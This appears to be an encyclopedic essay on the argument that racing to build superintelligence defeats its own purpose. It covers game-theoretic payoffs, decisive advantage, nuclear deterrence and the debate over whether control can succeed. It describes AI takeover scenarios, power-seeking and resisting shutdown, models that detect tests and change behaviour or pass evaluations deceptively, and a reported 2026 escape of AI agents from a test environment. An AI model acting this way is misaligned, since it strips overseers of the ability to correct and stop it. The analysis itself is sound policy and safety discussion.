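# The self-defeating AI race: the argument that whoever builds powerful AI first loses control of it

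## What the argument says and where it comes from

A race to build very powerful AI may defeat its own purpose, because the winner may be unable to control what it has built. Critics of the race add that the winner would then suffer along with the losers, so every competitor would do better if they all held back. The critics mean two races, one among the few companies that train the most capable AI models and one between the United States and China.

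Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers draw the line between the two in different places. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes AGI as a system that does almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person, which comes close to what others call superintelligence. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer meaningfully constrain or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Poor alignment does not by itself bring loss of control, since operators may still be able to switch a misaligned system off. The worry concerns systems capable enough to prevent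 that. In a safety framework of September 2024, Chinese regulators said they could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*.

### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Racers expect a great prize for being first.
2. The first builder may not be able to control what it builds.
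3. Racing makes that failure more likely.
4. The failure would harm the builder, its rivals and everyone else.
5. So each racer would do better if all held back.

Premise 1 concerns what racers believe, and it can be true even if the prize does not exist. *Please don't win the AI race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that opposes this belief, describes it as a narrative in which the first country to reach superintelligence dominates practically every sector and the loser hands the world order to its rival. The largest version of the prize is a decisive advantage, a lead so great that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist or deter its holder. Premises 2 and 4 depend on the same capability, because an AI strong enough to overpower a rival's armed forces would be a danger to its own builder if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) rest much of their case against racing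 on this point in *The Manhattan Trap*.

Premise 3 adds the effect of competition. A developer that spends another six months on testing gives its rivals six months to overtake it. Fear of rivals is enough to create this pressure, even if they aren't close. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* warns that the perception of an arms race may push companies and governments to cut corners on safety research, at a time when, in its view, Chinese developers were one to three years behind.

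A game played in Paris, which TIME attended, illustrates how the premises work together. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising in teams that included the United States and China. In one turn partway through, no team put any resources into safety research. In the simulated year 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity. The designers based the rules on their own view that very powerful AI is near and probably dangerous, so the ending is not evidence about real AI. The players' choices under those rules are slightly better evidence, but they come from a single session.

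Premise 4 differs from older worries about arms races in that the AI itself could win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count three dangers in a race between the superpowers. Two are familiar from the past: being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. The third is that humanity loses control of AI altogether. They argue that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of an international order that has never had a single ruler, but that if a superintelligence escaped, it might take that place instead.

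People who think the race must be run and won seldom dispute premise 1. They object to later premises, though not all to the same one. Many officials in the Trump administration doubt premise 2. Dean Ball, who helped to write the administration's AI plan of July 2025, told TIME that most of his former colleagues thought it unlikely that AI would improve itself in a runaway cycle. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, takes the danger seriously but questions premise 3. He sees no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win, since a country wins nothing if its AI works against it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that the arrival of superintelligence will be volatile and dangerous. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he concludes that this is a reason to lead, because only a healthy lead would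 give democracies a margin for error, and only American leadership could realistically bring about a regime to stop the technology from spreading. His objection concerns premise 5, since he does not expect all sides to hold back unless one of them is first far enough ahead to set the terms.

Premise 5 uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two competing shopkeepers must each decide whether to open on Sundays. A payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for one player. If both stay closed, each keeps his usual trade and has a day off (3 each). If one opens alone, he takes customers from the other (4 for him, 1 for the other). If both open, they share the usual trade but work an extra day (2 each). Opening is a dominant strategy, which means it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. Both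 opening is the equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing only his own choice, although both would prefer that both stayed closed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for opening alone were 2 instead of 4, each would prefer to stay closed as long as the other did, and the game would be a trust dilemma. The critics claim that the risk of losing control lowers the payoff of racing alone in the same way.

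### A strong version and a weak version

The argument has a strong and a weak version, which differ in premise 2. In the strong version, the first builder will almost certainly lose control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, put this bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the weak version, the risk is only large enough to outweigh the benefit of winning the race. Katzke and Futerman need only the weak version, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

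A little algebra shows how much changes. Let *V* be the value to a racer of winning and keeping control, −*L* the value of losing control, *R* the value of an outcome in which everyone holds back, and *p* the probability that the winner loses control. A racer who is certain to win can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. Holding back together is better whenever

*p* > (*V* − *R*) / (*V* + *L*).

In the strong version *p*, the probability of losing control, is close to 1 and the size of the prize hardly matters, while in the weak version the conclusion depends on the other numbers. For example, if the prize has a value of 10, joint restraint 4 and losing control −90, restraint is better when *p* is above 6 per cent. If losing control has a value of −20 instead, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

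Some researchers' estimates fall in this range. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found the field, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. These are personal judgements about AI in general, not about what would happen to the winner of a race. They would support the weak version of the argument if extinction counts as an enormous loss, but they don't support the strong version.

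The inequality is also incomplete because it compares winning only with an outcome in which everyone holds back. A government that believes its rival will go ahead regardless cannot choose that outcome. It must compare its own chance of losing control with its rival's, and with the prospect of living under a rival who succeeds. A person can therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still want to race.

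### Pandora's jar

Politicians and columnists often put the argument as an image, Pandora's box. Hesiod, in *Works and Days*, a Greek poem of about 700 BC, tells how Zeus took revenge for the theft of fire. He sent Pandora as a gift to Epimetheus, whose brother Prometheus had warned him never to accept anything from Zeus. Epimetheus accepted, and understood only when the evil was already his. Pandora then took the lid off a great jar, and hard toil, sickness and other ills scattered among people who until then had lived free of them. Only Hope stayed behind, under the rim. (The jar became a box in the sixteenth century, through a mistranslation that scholars usually attribute to Erasmus.)

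Modern retellings give Pandora a motive. Frampton (2026), in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all*, compares AI to a box that Zeus forbade Pandora to open and that she opened out of curiosity. Hesiod's poem has no such ban, but in it Epimetheus is warned not to accept the gift at all. This is arguably the better parallel, because a racer accepts something valuable before finding out what comes with it.

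The image of Pandora's jar fits the argument in two respects. Closing the jar does not bring back what has escaped, and the ills spread everywhere, including to the household that opened it. The image misleads in other respects. Developers build AI in steps, training, testing and releasing one model after another, and at each step they can learn something, change the design or stop, whereas the jar is opened once. They also influence what their models are like, while Pandora had no say in what her jar contained. Finally, Hesiod's story has only one jar and nobody racing to open it, so it has no counterpart to premise 3.

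The best-known official use of the image is Chinese, and English versions of it differ. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, answered a question on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to the official English account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he called for strong rules under the United Nations so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than the "Pandora's box". A China Daily article, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), describes a Pandora's box "of uncontrollable risks", but it does not put those last words in quotation marks, and they are not in the official account. Ding also warned that "disorderly competition" between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that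 people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) translates the phrase as "reckless competition", which makes him sound closer to the critics of racing than the official wording does.

On either wording, Ding was not asking for a halt. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not dare to press the accelerator without knowing that the brake works. He also did not mention a first builder who loses control. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, came closer to that idea in Paris a few weeks later. Zhao quoted her in the South China Morning Post as saying that if China and the United States work together, "they can always find a way to control the machine", but she was much less confident of this if they do not.

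Comparing AI to Pandora's box does not commit a writer to restraint. *We will have to learn to live with machines that can think* (2025), a Financial Times column, says that AI is already out of the box and concludes that we will have to live with it. On this view, the fact that AI's release cannot be reversed is a reason to adapt.

### Where the idea comes from

The fear that a race could destroy its winner is older than modern AI. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that this reaction could spread and ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe found that the burning region would radiate its energy away faster than the reaction could replace it. Teller and two co-authors gave the full calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, a year after the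 first test, and found a margin of safety even on pessimistic assumptions.

TIME compares the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere to AI researchers' uncertainty about whether machines smarter than people would be friends or foes. The comparison fits the stakes, because a burning atmosphere would have killed the Americans along with the Germans they were trying to beat. It is weaker on how to resolve the uncertainty. Bethe could settle the question on paper because he knew the laws that governed the reaction, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

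Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought competition into the discussion of AI in 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought the human era would end soon afterwards. He did not think fear would stop anyone. In the passage that TIME quotes, he wrote that laws against such machines would merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". Vinge stated both the danger and the main objection to premise 5 in the same essay.

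Most of the argument's present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom discussed how the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the rest of the world, and devoted much of the book to the difficulty of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces his interest in decisive advantage to the question of whether AI development should be open or closed, rather than to rivalry between great powers. It argues that officials in Washington later turned the idea into a reason to get ahead of China. Triolo also recalls a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

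The argument reached defence circles in 2018 through Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His report *Technology Roulette* covered military technology in general, including AI and engineered pathogens. Danzig argued that superiority is not the same as security, because complex systems bring accidents and side effects that cross borders, and he urged the United States to plan for them jointly with its rivals. Around the same time, a version of the argument appeared in the press with the opposite conclusion. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* argued that Beijing had to compete to win, even at the risk of unleashing a power it could not control.

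Katja Grace, an AI researcher, wrote the shortest statement of the modern argument in "AI is not an arms race", published in TIME in May 2023. She argued that one side can, at least in theory, get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared the racers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by walking carefully, but each is tempted to run because someone else might, and whoever runs may break the ice under everybody.

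The argument became part of a policy dispute in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Katzke and Futerman replied within weeks, and extended the commission's analogy in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). They point out that the United States won the race for the atomic bomb and held a monopoly for four years, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than it had ever been. The example supports part of their case by showing that a country can come first and end up less safe, but it does not bear on loss of control, because the bombs never acted on their own.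 Rendall and colleagues continued the reply in 2026, adding that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American push could provoke the race it was meant to win.

The matter became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). President Trump insisted that month that the United States would keep its lead. Beijing issued its own warnings but refused to slow down, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

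## What the first to build powerful AI is expected to gain

The winner of an AI race might gain profits, a stronger economy or better weapons, all of which a rival great power could bear. A decisive advantage would be unbearable because even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the loser. Some writers also require the advantage to last, which would exclude the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a definition under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "phase change" in AI development after which the leader could keep its advantage permanently.

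### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expects it to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead would have weapons at least two or three decades better than its rival's. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

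Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and the coalition left its government in power. Aschenbrenner argues separately that advanced AI could also defeat nuclear forces. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile still launched. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI improved fast enough, because the first superhuman systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone. These are conjectures about machines that nobody has built, and he concedes that unknown limits and frictions could slow progress.

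For a government that fears what a rival would do with powerful AI, much of the benefit of winning the race is keeping the rival from winning. Aschenbrenner argues that robot soldiers and police would obey a dictator perfectly, which would remove the threat of coups and revolts and could make the dictatorship permanent.

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. Military capability must jump very quickly, because a gradual rise would give other states time to build their own systems, or to interfere once they saw where the leader was heading. The new system must also undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country with better weapons of every other kind still cannot dictate to a rival that can destroy its cities. They also consider a leader that pulls away slowly, with each improvement helping to produce the next, but think this less likely because the losers would see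 the result coming and gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

### Three dangers that follow from the premise

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from supporters of the race. The first, which they do not try to prove, is that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. The second is that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. They argue that three dangers follow: attack by a rival, loss of control, and a concentration of power at home. Anyone who rejects the first assumption can also reject their conclusion, but gives up the main reason for racing.

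The danger of attack arises before anyone has finished building powerful AI. Nuclear states refrain from attacking one another because each could retaliate. An AI project that would remove this ability threatens every rival's survival, whatever its builders intend, and a rival has to act before the project is complete because afterwards it can no longer deter anyone. The rival might judge a limited strike on data centres and chip factories to be the smaller risk, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons that seemed unlikely to provoke a nuclear response. Supporters of the race have given rivals reason for alarm. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

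Katzke and Futerman argue that a builder who tries to avoid attack by working in secret faces a dilemma. If spying works, rivals can steal the research or the trained model itself, and the builder loses its lead. If spying fails, rivals who cannot keep up by theft have a reason to strike. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Strict security may also put off talented researchers, and gathering the work in a few guarded places makes it easier to destroy in one attack. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that weak security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. He wants to lock them down, but by Katzke and Futerman's argument, doing so successfully would give rivals a reason to strike.

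On their account a state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence means. In that case they are not racing, and there is nobody to beat.
- It deceives its rivals about its progress. This is unlikely to work, because such a project needs data centres, electricity and supply chains that other governments can watch.
- Its rivals expect to win. The race is then so close that the builder has no time to spare for safety.

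The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because spying can partly succeed. A rival that steals enough to stay a year behind may never catch up, yet still see no need to strike. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence, describes something similar in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the research institute RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans develop the technology first, then stealing the results and putting them to better use. Attacking the American laboratories would only disrupt that plan. But Mueller also warns that a state that had already built AGI might attack to stay ahead.

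Contributors to the collection disagree about whether speed makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which states misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, particularly while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

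Patell and Guest suggest a way to lower the risk without giving up the lead. The United States could promise not to use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival, and set penalties for breaking that promise. But the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when a penalty that looks heavy today might be trivial to a country with such an advantage, and a later government might have different aims. Still, partial reassurance may be enough, because rivals can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. Accepting the premise therefore means accepting some risk of attack, but it doesn't mean an attack is inevitable.

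The internal critique is strongest on loss of control. The premise that the system would be decisive makes a failure of control as grave as it could be, because the builder's own armed forces could not stop the system. It also makes failure more likely. A decisive system would have to beat every rival AI of its time as well as today's armies, and a developer could hardly get that far ahead unless capabilities rose extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research that improved them. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, with little time to find new ones. This part of the argument shows only that time would be short, not how much time developers would need. If control turned out to be simple, even a fast jump might leave enough time.

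If the first to build powerful AI keeps control of it, that control will belong to a particular company, project head or security agency. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever can defeat foreign armies can also defeat domestic opponents, so a coup would become far more likely and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. To prevent this, the system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. A hurried and secret project leaves the public little chance to decide those principles. The perfectly obedient robot police that Aschenbrenner describes would serve an American autocrat as well as a Chinese one, though he hopes the winners would resist the temptation to use them that way.

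Concentration of power differs from the other two dangers because the people in charge of the system might think they had won, even though citizens of a democracy would lose. This danger therefore gives voters and legislators, but not an ambitious ruler, a reason to oppose a race. Some citizens, though, might prefer the risk of autocracy at home to the certainty of rule from abroad.

Scott Alexander doubts that it would matter much who won the race if the AI stayed under control. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that such an AI would create so much wealth that anyone with a minimum of decency could let everybody live well, and he thinks even Xi Jinping has that much. If he is right, there is less to fear from a rival winning, and equally less to gain from winning first. His argument also relies heavily on the decency of a ruler whom nobody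 could remove.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes the condition about nuclear weapons in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. His argument covers superintelligence, which he includes in his definition of AGI. He argues that nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. An enemy's greater wealth and better conventional weapons do not overcome that protection today, and Fearon sees no reason they would if AI supplied them.

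AI would overturn nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even if each step were 99.9 per cent reliable, a plan with 1,000 independent steps, all of them necessary, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The defender can make a strike harder by using decoys, moving weapons at random and cutting command systems off from outside networks.

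Defence is even harder, according to Fearon, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a state could instead smuggle a bomb in or send it by undersea drone. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, and its model shows how much depends on it. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of succeeding, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails and *I* the cost of acting at all. A strike pays only if

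*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth more than 120 when π is 0.5, and more than 1,000 when π is 0.1. So credible retaliation makes waiting the sensible choice. In the AGI race, by contrast, waiting offers no safety, because the model assumes that a leader with an aligned AGI dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate and is left with almost nothing. Fearon would reject that assumption, since a country that comes second but keeps its submarines can still protect its vital interests.

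Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason for humility, but it is not evidence that a disarming strike is possible. Fearon also points out that even if a superintelligent system correctly predicted that a first strike would work, leaders would have to risk their cities on a forecast they could not test.

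Fearon's argument does less to reduce the other dangers. A state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still attack, though Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about both sides' fears in a crisis. Deterrence also works differently on an AI that has escaped control, because it has no cities of its own to lose. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting for themselves, but he does expect AGI to make biological and chemical weapons easier for individuals and small groups to obtain.

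### Whether the lead would last

The other condition, a very fast jump in capability, does not fit the history of earlier technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need other things to change around them. Electricity is their main example. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they had rebuilt their power systems so that each machine had its own motor.

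Armed forces were slow to adapt as well. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphy by 1900, but Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to fully adopt radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Being first also mattered less than having an industry to build on. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but lacked the engineers and factories to electrify its whole military. Ten years later, Russia's poor signals equipment and weak encryption helped the Germans defeat it at Tannenberg, where they captured 100,000 men. Russia did much better with submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Before the First World War it had 18 diesel-electric boats, some as good as any abroad. Ding and Dafoe use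 this contrast to argue that general backwardness does not explain Russia's failure with electricity.

Katzke and Futerman cite this work for the claim that a state can stay competitive without being at the technological forefront, but Ding and Dafoe also stress that laggards do not automatically catch up. The two claims are compatible if staying competitive depends on a strong industrial base. China and the United States both have one, so either could probably stay competitive after coming second in a technology that spread like electricity. A country without such a base might fall far behind both.

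One historical case cannot settle what AI will do, and Ding and Dafoe point out that some AI systems, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. AI might also speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues see possible early signs of this in how heavily AI engineering now relies on coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. Fearon replies that putting even a brilliant weapon design to use still depends on factories, training and organisations whose members want different things. These constraints would slow Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors more than his hackers, since a software attack needs few new factories.

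Scott Alexander argues that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country without the best stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. He thinks AI resembles the bombers unless it begins to improve itself at enormous speed. That would create a real race, but it would leave no chance to correct the system at one level of ability before it reached the next. Alexander criticizes people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as an all-or-nothing prize when discussing China. He doubted that such rapid self-improvement was likely with the methods of the time, but he was writing before GPT-5 existed, and that forecast is now more dated than his reasoning.

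### If the prize is smaller

If AI spreads gradually and deterrence holds, much of the internal critique no longer applies. Rivals have less reason to attack, a failure of control is less likely to be fatal, and no small group gains the power to rule everyone else. There is also less reason to race. In the inequality from the first section, suppose that winning is worth 5 instead of 10, joint restraint is still worth 4, and losing control costs 5 instead of 90. Restraint is then better when the risk of losing control is above 10 per cent, but even a racer certain of keeping control gains only one point over restraint. Governments would still compete, as they do over aircraft and computer chips, but they would not treat second place as a threat to their survival.

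*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable, alongside each side's capacity and uncertainty, and identifies four strategic worlds. Under some conditions, states do better by their own standards if they agree to halt the development of superintelligence. The analysis suggests that the room for such a halt is limited at present but grows as governments come to see loss of control as more harmful.

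A case between the two extremes, in which the prize is large but control is easy, would suit supporters of the race and is logically possible. A country might use AI systems that people direct closely to transform its industry and conventional forces, and gain a great deal without being able to disarm a nuclear power. Fearon allows that early users of AI could seize or defend marginal territory. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where better targeting might matter, and the difference would be very large for Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman leave room for this kind of competition because they distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general technological lead, which they do not oppose.

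A decisive advantage with easy control is harder to reach. The most likely route is for a leader to pull ahead slowly, improving its systems step by step with time to test each one. Katzke and Futerman consider this improbable, partly because rivals would see the outcome coming and step in. But if Mueller and Rendall and colleagues are right that rivals may well not attack, this obstacle is weaker than Katzke and Futerman suppose, and their case rests mainly on how fast the technology leaks abroad. Easy control would remove only one of the three dangers. A system that reliably followed orders would make the concentration of power worse, because the people giving the orders would no longer need anyone else's consent.

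## Whether the first builder could keep control

Premise 2 is that the first builder may be unable to control what it builds. Some writers think this loss of control is nearly certain, while others think it is very unlikely.

### Why control might fail

The strong version of the argument starts from the claim that AI will surpass human ability. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that engineers can add processors to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. But Go has fixed rules and every game ends with a clear result, so progress may be slower in work that has neither.

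Greater ability would be harmless if the system pursued the goals its builder intended, but developers do not write goals into a modern AI. They train it by scoring its behaviour while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the scores rise. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, just as a school that pays teachers by exam results may lead them to drill pupils rather than educate them. Or developers may reward the right behaviour without knowing what produces it. An AI that aims to help its users and one that aims at high scores will act alike as long as helping earns high scores, but they will act differently once the scoring stops or an easier way to score highly appears. Testing may not reveal the difference, since the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change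 their behaviour in response.

A wrong goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, and a system that is switched off cannot reach any goal. So a capable AI might seek power and resist shutdown even if nobody trained it to do either. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without malice towards ants.

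*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets stricter conditions for a deliberate takeover. The AI must choose a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to a takeover, and it must have a realistic chance of success. A system would not meet these conditions if it made no long-term plans or could get most of what it wanted peacefully. A long record of good behaviour is also less reassuring if the AI would rebel only when it could succeed, because it would behave well until then.

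Even a well-meaning system might be too fast for anyone to supervise. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company. Each of the executive's working days would last ten weeks for the staff, and a two-week holiday would last almost two years. Even with a loyal staff, the executive would be giving orders for a company that had already changed.

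Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, considers control meaningful only if people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. An aligned superintelligence might do what its builder would have wanted and still fail this test. Aguirre concludes that such systems would absorb power instead of granting it, and that the first builder would merely be the one who brings an uncontrollable power into the world. A government that races in order to be in command would be defeated by this outcome even if its citizens lived well. Import AI, a newsletter whose author works at Anthropic, says Aguirre's essay points at some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

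The comparison with the chief executive leaves out a developer's ability to decide how fast its machines run and when they must wait for approval. Aguirre answers that competition and the wish for profit push developers to delegate more and wait less. He allows that developers might be able to build controlled superintelligence by gradually extending the abilities of systems with mathematically proven properties, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of present practice. His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what will happen if the race continues, since a builder willing to go slowly might have a better chance of keeping control.

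Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. On their book's website, under the heading *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, they argue that solving alignment would normally take much trial and error, and that superintelligence leaves no room for error. The operators at Chernobyl had a reactor that scientists understood and safety manuals that they neglected, and it still exploded. AI engineers have no comparable manuals, because they do not understand what goes on inside their systems. In these circumstances, they say, the builders' good intentions make no difference, because an AI does not take on people's preferences just because they are the ones building it.

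This is also their reason for accepting premise 4. If the builder's wishes never became the system's goals, the system has no more reason to spare its builder than to spare anyone else. Their argument depends heavily on developers getting only one try. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the first system able to overpower them will be the first real test of whether those lessons carry over. Critics who expect progress to come in many small steps, each much like the last, will find this less convincing.

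### The case that control is possible

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world, and argue that humans owe their power mostly to their tools, which will include AI. On this view, people can control a system without outwitting it. They can restrict its access, monitor and audit what it does, and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, as engineers already do with other dangerous machinery.

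Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a wrong goal would go unnoticed until it was too late. Before anyone put an AI in charge of something important, it would have to prove itself on many less important tasks, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a sufficiently capable system would pass these tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can develop ways to detect.

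They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because the limits on these tasks lie in the world rather than in the forecaster's brain. Rendall and colleagues cite an experiment relevant to the second prediction, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), in which AI beat champion debaters. The result makes human performance look less like an upper limit, but it does not refute the prediction, because changing people's minds in a debate is not the same as getting them to act against their own interests.

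Some researchers go further and think that alignment itself is fairly easy. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have advantages that parents and governments lack. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, test it in the same situation thousands of times, and undo a change that turns out badly. Parents can do none of this, and most children still grow up to be decent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can read the numbers without knowing what they mean, and that children, unlike models, start with a human brain. Both replies somewhat weaken the case that alignment is easy, but neither shows that it will fail.

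A still more hopeful possibility is that a superintelligence would discover the right moral values for itself. Philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same values, and Rendall and colleagues point out that recognising a value does not guarantee acting on it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain substantial power, but questions whether people would then lose theirs. Aguirre's argument also depends on the answer, because a society may give machines a great deal of power and still keep enough to correct them.

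### Whether AI could do the research

Many people in the field hope that AI will solve the alignment problem for them. Researchers would first satisfy themselves that today's AI agents are trustworthy. Those agents would then work out how to align a slightly more capable generation, which would do the same for the next. If the steps were small enough, no human would have to align a superintelligence directly.

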